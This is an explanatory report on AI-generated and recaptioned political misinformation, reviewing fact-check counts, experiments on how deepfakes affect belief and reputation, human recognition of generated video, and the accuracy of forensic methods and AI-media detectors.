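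Agência Lupa, a Brazilian fact-checking organisation, surveyed 1,294 AI-related fact-checks in at least ten languages, all indexed by Google's Fact Check Explorer, a search tool for published fact-checks. It counted 160 in 2023, 578 in 2025 and already 205 by March 2026 (Ferreira, 2026, *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns*). English accounted for 427 of the total, Spanish for 198 and Portuguese for 111.

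Lupa gives no total for all falsehoods, so its numbers can't show whether AI fakes grew faster than other kinds. Its numbers are also far from complete. EDMO's network alone published 667 AI-related fact-checks in the last three months of 2025, more than Lupa found worldwide for that whole year. The growth Lupa describes is probably real, since EDMO and Full Fact saw it as well, but the totals are a poor guide to how many AI fakes there are.

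### A tally that separates the kinds

None of the 2026 counts so far distinguishes recaptioned media from text-only falsehoods. The verification website ImageWhisperer does. For ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), its operators ran more than 65 searches through Google's fact-check index, using words such as "viral", "election" and "India". They merged articles about the same claim, and then an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the claims into types. The May 2026 edition covers 379 claims from 32 organisations. Grouping its labels by the definitions used here gives these totals:

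| Kind | ImageWhisperer's labels | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Recaptioned media | Old media in a new context; out-of-context media | 130 |
| Edited media | Manipulated image; manipulated video | 12 |
| Deepfakes | AI-generated image; AI-generated video; deepfake video | 60 |
| Mainly words | Fabricated text, statistics, quotations, satire, conspiracy theories | 130 |
| Unclear | Fake screenshots; misleading videos | 21 |
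| No type listed | None | 26 |

By these labels, recaptioned items outnumber deepfakes by a little over two to one. The published summary gives a higher figure for AI, 94 claims (25%), but this appears too high. It includes 16 fabricated screenshots, nine changes to text labels and three collages, all of which people can make with ordinary software. Without them, 66 claims (17%) remain, close to the number of deepfakes in the table and to EDMO's figures for the summer. The 29% that ImageWhisperer reported for January may be too high for the same reason.

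The tally is rough in other ways. English-language results take priority, and 151 of the 379 claims were aimed at South Asia, against 26 at Europe. ImageWhisperer warns that the model may put some borderline cases in the wrong category. The total fell by 56% from the previous period, but the May edition probably missed the second half of the month, since it combines two source files dated 13 and 15 May. The gap between 130 and 60 is wide enough that a fair number of labelling errors wouldn't close it, but the counts are too rough to give a precise ratio, let alone show a trend.

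### What fact-checkers choose to check

Every count above includes only claims that a fact-checker chose to investigate. Full Fact (2026) says it checks claims in public debate that are of public interest. It also reviews posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads through a programme run by their owner, Meta. A misleading picture in a private family chat is less likely to reach a fact-checker than the same picture on a public page.

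How fact-checkers choose what to examine can badly distort the share of each kind in their articles. Suppose 1,000 misleading items are circulating, of which 100 are deepfakes and 900 are cheapfakes. If fact-checkers examine 30% of the deepfakes, because they are new and alarming, but only 10% of the cheapfakes, they will publish 30 articles about deepfakes and 90 about cheapfakes. Deepfakes will then make up 25% of the articles but only 10% of the items in circulation.

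The counts could also understate deepfakes, because fact-checkers may not recognise a good one or may be unable to say how it was made. Full Fact admits that it is sometimes hard to be certain how an image or video was created, and a cautious fact-checker might leave AI out of the verdict. None of the counts here shows whether this error is larger than the opposite one.

A random sample of posts would avoid the problem. Dufour and colleagues cite a study in which Yang and colleagues annotated randomly chosen political images from Facebook and found that many contained misinformation. Doctored images and images attached to misleading posts were two of the four main types. But random sampling is laborious, because someone has to examine every sampled post and most contain nothing false.

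Counts of fact-check articles also don't measure how many people saw each claim, since a video seen by a million people counts the same as a post seen by 500. EDMO lists the four false stories that circulated most widely according to its members' reports. In October 2025, three of the four involved AI: images of Hurricane Melissa, videos of the Louvre robbery and a picture of Zelensky in platform shoes. AI content made up only 12% of that month's fact-check articles. The list is short and doesn't measure views, but it suggests that a few AI fakes may spread much further than their share of fact-checks implies. Wide circulation doesn't establish harm either, which was the question in the study of 112 AI items.

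In January 2026, three of EDMO's four most widespread stories circulated as both cheapfakes and deepfakes. People illustrated Venezuelan celebrations of Nicolás Maduro's capture with AI-generated scenes and with real footage from elsewhere, and did the same for protests in Iran and the United States. For stories like these, it may matter less which kind is more common, because a checker who exposes one picture will soon find one of the other kind.

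### Whether cheapfakes still dominate

EDMO's 18% for October 2026 leaves 82% of false claims as "not AI", a group that includes claims with no misleading media as well as cheapfakes. Before Denmark's election in March 2026, for instance, a politician falsely said that Muslim immigration had risen by 124% under the prime minister. A fact-check of that statement would count as "not AI", but the statement involved no faked picture. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports Full Fact's finding that misleading use of genuine information is more common than outright fabrication. That finding doesn't isolate cheapfakes either, since genuine information can be a statistic as easily as a photograph.

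If AI content makes up 18% of the articles, as in the EDMO figure, cheapfakes outnumber it as long as they make up more than 22% of the rest. In ImageWhisperer's sample, recaptioned and edited media made up about 48% of the claims that had a listed type and were not deepfakes. Even half that proportion would keep cheapfakes ahead across the EU. The margin is much narrower in Italy, where 42 of 133 articles were AI items and cheapfakes would need to make up more than 46% of the other 91. They may do so, but Italian fact-checkers could already be seeing about as many AI fakes as cheapfakes.

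Any lead cheapfakes have over deepfakes seems to come mostly from recaptioning. In ImageWhisperer's sample, deepfakes outnumbered conventionally edited pictures and videos by 60 to 12, so deepfakes may have become more common than conventional edits, with false captions still more common than either. In the Philippine count from 2025, by contrast, shallowfakes outnumbered likely deepfakes by 24 to 11. But that count covered a single country a year earlier, and its shallowfakes included fabricated social media posts, some of which ImageWhisperer would have labelled as fake screenshots.

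## What experiments show about belief and reputation

Researchers test how a fake affects the people who see it by showing versions of a false claim to randomly formed groups and comparing the groups' answers. Counts of fact-checks don't measure this effect. The experiments measure up to three outcomes: how credible the clip seems, whether viewers believe the claim it supports, and what they think of the person it shows. These outcomes can diverge, since someone may doubt a video of a politician but still come away with a false idea of her views and like her less.

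### One lie, four versions of a clip

The von der Leyen experiment measured all three outcomes. Between 28 April and 12 May 2023, Weikmann and colleagues showed each of 802 Austrian adults one of four versions of a Facebook post with a clip of up to 25 seconds. One group saw the authentic Vatican News clip with an accurate caption about Christianity and peace in Europe. The other three groups saw the recaptioned, edited or deepfake version, each with a caption claiming that only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome.

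Von der Leyen never mentioned refugees in the recaptioned clip itself, but the edited clip and the deepfake made her appear to welcome Christian refugees. Even the deepfake was milder than the caption, since in it she called Christian refugees from Ukraine "particularly welcome".

Participants rated how factually correct and authentic the post was on seven-point scales. They also rated von der Leyen's integrity and said how much they agreed with four false statements, including that she favours giving preference to Christian refugees.

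The table compares each false version with the authentic one using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. With a d of 0.30, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other group about 58% of the time. With 0.63, this rises to about 67%.

| Version | Credibility | Belief that she favours Christian refugees | Her integrity |
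|---|---|---|---|
| Recaptioned | 0.26 lower (not significant) | 0.23 higher (not significant) | 0.12 lower (not significant) |
| Edited | 0.31 lower | 0.44 higher | 0.18 lower (not significant) |
| Deepfake | 0.63 lower | 0.30 higher | 0.30 lower |

The values 0.12 and 0.18 come from averages that Weikmann and colleagues published, but don't appear in their paper. The paper reports the deepfake's average credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals imply 2.73, so the effect sizes are safer to use.

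Viewers found the deepfake less credible than the edited clip (d = 0.32), the recaptioned clip (d = 0.39) and the authentic clip. Even so, the deepfake and the edited clip both made viewers modestly more likely to accept the false claim about von der Leyen. Average agreement was 3.47 among people who saw the authentic clip, 4.01 after the deepfake and 4.25 after the edited clip. Four is the middle of the scale, so the average shifted from mild disagreement to roughly neutral. No version changed agreement with the other three statements, which were about the EU and its politicians in general.

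With about 200 people in each group and a correction for multiple comparisons, a difference had to reach a d of roughly 0.26 to count as significant, so a nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a smaller effect. The recaptioned clip's effect on belief fell just short of that threshold and did not differ significantly from the deepfake's. Only the deepfake made people think significantly worse of von der Leyen than the authentic clip did, but the experiment did not establish that it hurt her reputation more than the edited clip did.

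Weikmann and colleagues also tested whether the false versions changed beliefs because people found them credible, and found no sign of this. They suggest that seeing and hearing von der Leyen say the words left a memory that outlasted viewers' doubts, but say their experiment can't identify the mechanism. Some participants may also have simply reported what the clip had said. The result depends on one question, which participants answered minutes after watching, and it resembled an earlier question about the clip's content. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by placing the later question near the end, among other false statements.

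It is also unclear why the deepfake hurt von der Leyen's image. In an unplanned analysis, people with stronger anti-immigration attitudes judged her more harshly after seeing it. The clip showed her welcoming refugees, so some viewers may have objected to that rather than to the discrimination.

### Fake video and fake text

Many experiments compare a fake video with the same false claim in writing. If the video persuades no better than the text, it adds little to what liars could already do.

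*Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024), by Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, reports two experiments with similar anti-immigration messages, one using cheapfakes and the other deepfakes. People found neither type of fake more credible than the same disinformation as text, and they found the deepfakes less credible than the cheapfakes. The ranking matches the Austrian result, although comparing two experiments gives weaker evidence than comparing randomly assigned groups within one experiment.

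Recaptioned video was also no more credible than text or a still image in two experiments, with 874 and 733 people, reported in *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media?* (2025). Both experiments used genuine material in a false context. The cheapfakes could still mislead people and damage the targeted politician when other users endorsed them. Recaptioned clips often reach people through someone they know, so an experiment that shows the post without any endorsement may understate the post's effect.

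The subject of the claim matters too. In *Beyond textual disinformation*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed 982 Americans false claims about either the missing airliner MH370 or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The claims appeared as text, AI-generated still images or recaptioned real videos. Recaptioned video was more credible and engaging only for the claims about Ukraine.

The largest of these comparisons used deepfakes that the researchers made with industry partners and a professional actor. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, describe two experiments they ran on about 5,700 Americans in autumn 2020. In the first, participants scrolled through a news feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about the candidate Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video,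 an audio clip, text or a skit. Other feeds had a genuine attack advert or no extra item.

The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis. The video made people feel slightly worse about Warren than the audio or text did, but the difference was not significant, and neither was the difference between the video and the attack advert.

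Two other experiments did find an advantage for video or sound. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people fakes that accused an innocent politician of a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Fake videos worsened people's attitudes to the politician and made them less likely to say they would vote for him, while text alone did not. It made no difference whether Dan made the videos with conventional editing or AI. The politician was fictitious, which may explain the contrast with the Warren experiment. Viewers had no earlier opinion of him, so a single video could make up most of what they knew.

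The other experiment tested what an amateur could do. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* describes how Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked an undergraduate to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with publicly available tools. They showed 443 people in Ireland true news stories and an invented one about either Simon Harris, now the deputy prime minister, or the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of participants "remembered" the invented event after reading about it, compared with 14% after an audio or video deepfake and 25% after a deepfake made with a paid service.

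The effect on votes was less consistent. The paid version reduced people's desire to vote for Harris by 23%, and audio alone reduced it by 31%, but no version changed their intention to vote for McDonald. When the researchers asked at the end which stories were false, 76% to 78% identified the invented one. A third also called a true story false, so some of that success probably came from general suspicion.

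These experiments don't show that people are generally more likely to believe a lie because it comes as a deepfake. They leave open whether a deepfake would attract more attention than a false headline, because participants see whatever the researcher shows them, whereas people on social media may scroll past a dull headline.

### Losing reputation without being believed

In 2021, Hameleers and three colleagues ran experiments with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands, following the effects of deepfakes for about a week. They published the results as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the US Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

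Participants found both clips far less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that the damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters. People who already disliked Pelosi or Buma had less room to lower their opinion. The American participants did not become more sympathetic to the riot that the clip showed Pelosi defending.

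Most of the damage from a single viewing had faded by the end of the week, but a real campaign might repeat the clip or add others like it. Seeing the Pelosi video twice did more harm to her reputation but did not make her supposed statement more believable. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* describes an international study in which repetition did increase belief, especially among people who got their news mainly from social media. Perhaps the Pelosi message was too out of character for repetition to make it more believable.

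*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands saw deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. A plausible message made the deepfake substantially more credible, but an implausible one did more damage to the politician's reputation. An outrageous fake that many people doubt may therefore do more harm than a believable one. A ranking of fakes by credibility, such as the one from Austria, is a poor guide to which will most harm the person shown.

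A low credibility score can also mean either that viewers think a video is fake or that they think the politician in it is insincere. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate From Reality?*, Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) asked 601 people to explain in their own words how they responded to political deepfakes. Those who distrusted the plausible deepfake mostly said that the politician was insincere, and had not necessarily noticed that the video was fake. Someone who thinks "she's lying" will give a clip a low mark for accuracy while accepting that she said the words, and may well think less of her. This could explain some of the cases in which reputations fell although viewers "doubted" the clip.

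### What fact-checks and warnings repair

The evidence on whether fact-checks can repair a reputation is conflicting. In the Pelosi and Buma experiments, some participants read a point-by-point fact-check right after the video. Petrova reports that it made them believe the clip even less but did not reverse the damage to the politicians' reputations. General advice on spotting false news, which other participants read before the video, had almost no measurable effect. In Dan's experiment, by contrast, a journalist's fact-check substantially reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

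One possible reason is that people already doubted the Pelosi and Buma clips, so a fact-check gave them little new information. A correction can change beliefs more when people have believed the fake. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, and the experiments also used different politicians and messages.

Warning people before they watch doesn't fully protect them either. In three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) asked people to judge someone's guilt after watching a deepfake confession. For the first two, they filmed an actor playing a local official who admits in a bar to taking a bribe, then swapped in another actor's face. A control group saw the original film with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words.

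In the first experiment, 75 people saw the deepfake after a warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Of these, 53% judged the official guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 12% of the control group. Distrust of the warning does not fully explain this result, because 54% of the 52 who said they thought the video was a deepfake still used it to conclude that he was guilty.

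In the second experiment, some groups received no warning and one read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The third used a different story, in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat, and a generator trained on three minutes of footage of the actor. The table shows the share of people who judged the person guilty because of the video.

| Video | No warning | General reminder | Specific warning |
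|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86% | 62% | 47% |
| Bribe, genuine film | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Eating meat, genuine film | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

Specific warnings helped, but about half the people who read one still relied on the deepfake. When the researchers put the same warning on the genuine bribe film, the share who relied on it fell from 90% to 66%, so a mistaken label can make people discount real evidence. The general reminder lowered judgements of guilt but did not make people more likely to say that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such reminders because they may spread distrust of all video.

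The main weakness of these experiments is that the official and the influencer were fictional. A participant could accept that the film was fake and still assume that, in the story, the man took the bribe. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Judgements about a real person, with a known record and a chance to reply, could differ.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues found a similar pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain (*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, 2026). Participants read about a hit-and-run, and most then watched an AI-generated witness name a politician, again fictional, as the driver. A deepfake warning reduced the video's effect on how guilty he seemed, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than did people who had only read the case notes. In the second experiment, some participants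 also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and the convictions cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with its effect on an unwarned group that heard she was a respected doctor.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep relying on the fake witness after a warning because the warning leaves them with no other answer to who was driving. If so, a correction should work better when it explains what really happened. Fact-checkers can often do this for a cheapfake, for instance by showing that the "Riyadh" footage came from Dubai. For a fully synthetic clip, they may be able to say only that the event didn't happen.

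### How well people recognise generated video

People do somewhat better than chance at recognising the output of recent generators. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes in November 2025. Half the clips were real and half came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Each person judged 18 clips. They were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well on AI clips (61.5%) as on real ones (63.5%).

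An error rate like that makes suspicion a poor guide when most clips are real. If 50 of the 1,000 clips in someone's feed were AI-generated, the viewer would, at these rates, correctly suspect about 31 of them and wrongly suspect about 347 real clips. Only about one in 12 of the suspected clips would be AI-generated.

Participants were also poor judges of their own skill. The least accurate quarter expected to get 59% right but got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Participants whose certainty exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share clips they took to be real. This is a correlation, and asking about certainty and sharing together may have strengthened it.

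People's ability to spot AI video varies widely with how it was made. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. Participants classified 60% correctly overall. They recognised 79% of the clips in which AI had animated a still picture and 49% of those in which it had extended a real video beyond the edges of the frame. They recognised only 43% of the clips that Veo 3 had generated from a written prompt, so they took these for real more often than not. The figure for each technique comes from only six clips, and the researchers used different generators for different techniques, so the gap may partly reflect the generator.

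Participants in that experiment also misjudged real footage, correctly classifying 64% of the real clips but only about 48% of the real nature scenes. A beautiful landscape can look artificial to people who have seen many generated ones. In Barari and colleagues' second experiment, party loyalty often led people to dismiss real footage that embarrassed their own side.

Other tests give higher or lower figures, depending on the material. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people correctly classified 75.3% of clips. The fakes included obvious changes of visual style, which people found easier to spot than small alterations to part of a real scene. *Is this real?* reports that people did no better than chance with deepfake still images but did better with videos. A score from one set of clips is therefore a poor predictor of how well people will spot other deepfakes.

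Even a perfect score in these tests would not protect anyone from recaptioned media, for which "real" is the correct answer.

### Whether the older results still hold

Many of the deepfakes in these experiments were made with tools that are now out of date. Barari and colleagues ran their experiments in 2020, and Hameleers and colleagues tested the Pelosi and Buma videos in 2021. The von der Leyen deepfake, from spring 2023, combined a phone app with a human imitator, and Weikmann and colleagues describe it as decent but not flawless. They also point to earlier experiments in which high-quality deepfakes were as credible as authentic video. Viewers in Austria may have doubted the deepfake because it was badly made, and a better one could well have been as credible as the edited clip, or more so.

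The voice is a likely weak point in deepfakes. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* reports that participants recognised 83% of deepfakes in which an actor imitated the politician, but only 72% of those with synthetic speech. Imitators or voice actors also supplied the voices in the von der Leyen, Pelosi and Buma deepfakes, so those clips may have been easier to doubt than ones with a good voice clone. The Irish experiment also suggests this, since the paid service's output led to more false memories than the other deepfakes did. In Clark and Lewandowsky's September 2024 experiment with the vegan influencer, people who received no warning relied on the generated confession about as often as on the filmed one.

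Better tools can't make every message believable. In Barari and colleagues' second experiment, participants tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Only 21% correctly identified a short clip in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. Even a flawless video of that resignation would have met with disbelief, because viewers would expect to have heard the news elsewhere. Cheapfake makers have an advantage because they start from something that really happened or that the person really said. Deepfake makers can get the same advantage by inventing something modest, but *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* suggests that this may do less damage to the person's reputation.

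The finding that deepfakes are less credible than cheapfakes is the most likely to be out of date, because better generators remove some of the reasons for doubt. The finding that a doubted fake can still do harm is more likely to still hold. It appears in studies that used an app and an imitator in Austria, voice actors in the United States and the Netherlands, and, for judgements of guilt, an AI-generated witness in Spearing and colleagues' experiments. Better generators don't give viewers any new protection against that harm.

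It is harder to say how large the effects would be today, because the tests with recent generators mostly used silent scenes of strangers or landscapes, which viewers could judge only by the picture. When viewers know the politician in a clip, they can also consider whether she would say such a thing. To settle the ranking, researchers would need to repeat the Austrian comparison with a deepfake from a current generator, preferably with more than 200 people for each version of the clip.

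## Looking for traces of editing or generation in the file

Viewers recognise generated video only a little better than chance, so verifiers also analyse the file itself. They can use media forensics to check its pixels, sound and compression for traces of editing, and they can run it through an AI-media detector. Forensics is better suited to edited media and detectors to deepfakes, though their uses overlap. For example, a face pasted into a photograph can disturb the image's noise whether the face came from another photograph or from a generator.

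### Sensor noise

Some cells in a camera's sensor record slightly more than others under the same light. These differences stay much the same for years, so their pattern across the sensor works as a faint fingerprint of the camera. If I is the light reaching a cell and K is that cell's fixed deviation, the camera records roughly I × (1 + K), plus random noise that changes with every shot.

To find a camera's fixed noise pattern, an examiner takes perhaps 50 photographs with it, subtracts a smoothed copy from each and averages what is left. Averaging 50 photographs shrinks the random noise to about a seventh (one divided by the square root of 50), while the fixed pattern remains. The examiner then subtracts a smoothed copy from the photograph being checked and measures how well what is left matches the pattern, one area at a time. A match across the whole frame links the photograph to the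 camera. If everything matches except the area around one person, someone may have pasted that person in.

The method requires the camera or many unedited photographs taken with it. A court may be able to obtain these, but someone checking a viral post rarely can. Very dark areas contain little of the pattern, and a phone that blends several exposures into one picture can weaken it. A single mismatched patch is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove editing.

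### Repeated compression

The JPEG format saves space by dividing a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describing each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. Larger steps give smaller files and leave more distinctive gaps between the possible values.

Suppose a camera uses a step of 5 for one of these patterns, so the stored values include 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. If someone opens the photograph in an editor and saves it with a step of 3, those values become 0, 6, 9, 15, 21, 24 and 30. A photograph saved only once with a step of 3 would also contain 3, 12, 18 and 27, so their absence suggests earlier compression. In a real photograph, other rounding blurs the gaps, so examiners usually look for values that are unexpectedly rare rather than missing.

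Compressing a photograph twice is normal, and a newspaper does it whenever it crops a picture and saves the result. Examiners are more interested in differences within one picture. If the background has the gaps left by double compression and one figure does not, the figure probably came from a file with a different history. A pasted piece can also have a grid of compression blocks that doesn't line up with the grid around it.

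### Light, sound and joins

An examiner can test the light in an outdoor photograph by drawing lines from points on the shadows, each through the point on the object that cast that part of the shadow. If the sun is the only light source, all the lines should meet at one point, often outside the frame. A line that misses this point suggests the object came from a scene with different light. The test needs clear shadows, so it doesn't work on an overcast day.

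Sound recordings contain the echo of the room and sometimes a faint hum from the electricity supply, at 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. An editor who cuts a word also cuts the hum beneath it, which may leave a jump in the hum's wave at the join. Splicing in another recording can change the echo and background noise mid-sentence. An examiner would listen for such a change in the edited von der Leyen clip, since the added sound came from interviews with another broadcaster.

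Slowing a video can leave traces in its frames. At three-quarters speed, 60 frames have to fill the time that 80 normally would. Simple software repeats 20 of them, so one frame in four of the slowed video is a duplicate. More elaborate software generates new frames in between, which may smear fast movements.

A cut in a continuous shot makes heads and hands appear to jump. The jump is evidence that something is missing, but it doesn't show what. An examiner could find the cuts in the Rahul Gandhi clip without learning that they had removed the word "not". Television interviews also contain many cuts that aren't meant to mislead, so comparing a clip with the full recording is more informative than any measurement of the clip alone.

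### How an AI-media detector reaches a verdict

Forensic examiners look for traces they can describe in advance. The developers of an AI-media detector instead give a neural network many files labelled "real" or "fake" and adjust it until its answers mostly match the labels. Training determines which features the network uses, and the developers may not know exactly what those features are.

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a detector made by BitMind, the company they work for. Its training data comes largely from an open competition in which some participants earn rewards for generating fakes and others for building detectors that catch them. For images, the finished system combines four networks. Each network produces two numbers for the picture, one for "real" and one for "fake", and the system averages each number across the networks. If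 d is the "fake" average minus the "real" average, the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A difference of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88.

Many image generators first produce a picture in a compressed form and then expand it to full size, which leaves faint regularities among neighbouring pixels. Miyachi and Uys suspect their detector relies partly on these regularities. It was almost perfect on generators that work this way and much worse on one with a different design, though they note exceptions to this pattern.

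Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score at which the verdict becomes "AI". A common choice is 0.5. Lowering it catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

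A detector can rank files fairly well and still misclassify many of them. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested three commercial tools on political videos. Hive Moderation had the highest AUC, 0.78, but correctly classified only 45% of the videos at the usual threshold. Incode correctly classified 77% of the videos it accepted, even though its AUC was 0.45, which means it tended to score fakes slightly lower than genuine videos. Its accuracy could still be high because most of the videos were fake, so a tool that called nearly all of them fake would usually be right.

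A score of 0.99 does not necessarily mean a 99% probability that an item is fake. In one collection, about 87% of the items that BitMind's detector scored at around 0.65 were fake. On another, with many degraded images, the detector was badly overconfident. Different tools can also disagree about the same video. When the German broadcaster DW checked a video of an emerald necklace, free detection tools were inconclusive, but a detector from Vera.ai rated another image from the video as AI-generated with 99% confidence. DW also compared the necklace with the real one, which has ten drop-shaped pendants and five diamond petals around each small emerald, and found that the one in the video had nine pendants and four petals. Anyone with a photograph of the real necklace can repeat that comparison without relying on a detector's score.

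### What survives on a platform

Social media platforms usually shrink and recompress what people upload, which affects some traces of editing or generation much more than others. Nearly 87% of the images that Lin and colleagues collected had resolutions of 720p or 480p, far below what a modern phone records.

| Trace | What it can show | After shrinking and recompression |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | The camera used, or a patch from elsewhere | Much weaker, often unusable |
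| Earlier compression | A patch with a different history | Mostly overwritten |
| Shadows | An object from a scene with different light | Usable if the shadows are still clear |
| Echo, hum and background noise | A join in the sound | Changes in echo may remain; faint hum often doesn't |
| Cuts and repeated frames | Removed or slowed footage | Cuts remain; repeated frames may not |
| Generator traces | Machine-made pixels | Weaker, but often detectable |

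Miyachi and Uys tested how JPEG compression and shrinking affect the detection of generator traces, using a large benchmark of fakes from the identity-verification company Sumsub. Their detector's AUC was 0.936 on the original images, 0.855 after JPEG compression and 0.799 after shrinking. The best threshold for classifying an image as fake can also shift. On images collected from Facebook, the detector still ranked fakes above genuine pictures almost perfectly, but at the 0.5 threshold its accuracy, averaged across fake and genuine pictures, was 91%, compared with 95% on images from Reddit and Twitter.

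Lin and colleagues found that further compression made little difference for most detectors. They suggest this is because platforms had already processed the test files, damaging the traces that detectors look for. A verifier who gets the file from the person who recorded it will therefore have more traces to work with than one who downloads a copy from social media.

### Tests on media from real circulation

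Most detectors did very well in their developers' own tests, which mainly used fakes made in laboratories. To test detectors on fakes that people had encountered, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images for *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. The items came from 88 websites and had circulated in 2024. Users of social media or of the checking service TrueMedia.org had flagged them as possibly AI-made. People tend to flag items they can't judge, so this collection is probably harder to judge than an average feed.

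The nine open-source detectors in the main comparison had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on their developers' test data. On the new collection, their AUCs fell to between 0.43 and 0.63, and several were close to chance. Commercial detectors did better. In December 2024, the best were 78% accurate on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. Of the images that the best image detector flagged, 99% were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

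Those figures are now a historical baseline, since both generators and detectors have changed. In September 2025, Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political fakes and suspected fakes. The best academic detector for images had an AUC of 0.75, and the best for video had 0.74. Among the commercial tools, Reality Defender had an accuracy of 94% and an AUC of 0.96 on images.

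That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because about 86% of the images were fake, so simply labeling every image fake would have been right that often. Only four of the nine commercial image tools beat that rule, and none of the three video tools beat the equivalent rule for videos. The collection also contained only about 32 genuine images, too few to measure how often a good tool wrongly flags a real photograph.

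Lin and colleagues counted conventionally edited pictures, memes and cartoons as fakes, so a detector that correctly found no AI in a photoshopped picture would be marked wrong. The results therefore partly measure how well the tools detect fakes that many of them weren't built to detect. The test is a poor measure of AI detection alone, but it is realistic for a user who uploads a suspicious picture and asks whether it is "fake".

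They also tested chatbots, and GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.97 on images and 0.85 on videos. Lin and colleagues point out that paid chatbots can retrieve information online, and an existing fact-check of a famous fake could well reveal the answer. This retrieval helps when a fact-check exists, but a high score achieved that way is little evidence of how well a chatbot would detect a fake too new to have been checked.

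In July 2026, Miyachi and Uys published results for an April 2026 version of their detector. They also ran it on Deepfake-Eval-2024, so the results give some idea of progress.

| Media | Detector | Tested by | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, images | Best commercial, December 2024 | Chandra and colleagues | 0.90 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, images | BitMind, April 2026 | Miyachi and Uys | 0.92 |
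| Deepfake-Eval-2024, video | Best commercial, December 2024 | Chandra and colleagues | 0.79 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, video | BitMind, April 2026 | Miyachi and Uys | 0.82 |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, audio | Best commercial, December 2024 | Chandra and colleagues | 0.93 |
| Political images | Reality Defender, September 2025 | Lin and colleagues | 0.96 |
| Political video | GPT-5, September 2025 | Lin and colleagues | 0.85 |

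On the 2024 collection, BitMind's newer detector is roughly level with the earlier commercial leader on images and at most slightly ahead on video. Other companies may have improved more. Miyachi and Uys had a commercial interest in a good result, which makes their less flattering figures more believable. When they set the threshold so that only 1% of genuine files would be flagged, the detector caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, it caught 224 of 385 fake videos (58%) and wrongly flagged 59 of 429 genuine ones (14%).

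Most of the correct answers used in these tests came from people, not detectors. Chandra and colleagues' labelling team used reverse image search, looked up quotations and compared clips with full-length originals. When the first group of labellers had not largely agreed that an item was fake, political specialists on Lin and colleagues' team consulted fact-checking websites.

### Current generators, partial edits and voices

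Detectors can keep up with new video generators if their developers keep retraining them. Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of a detector on videos from generators that included Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The November 2025 version, which had not been trained on any videos from these generators, had an AUC of 0.864. The April 2026 version, which had been trained on other videos from the same generator families, reached 0.936. That is well above its 0.82 on the circulating videos from 2024, even though the generators are newer. The difference is probably due more to the material than to its age, because circulating videos include partial alterations and poor copies.

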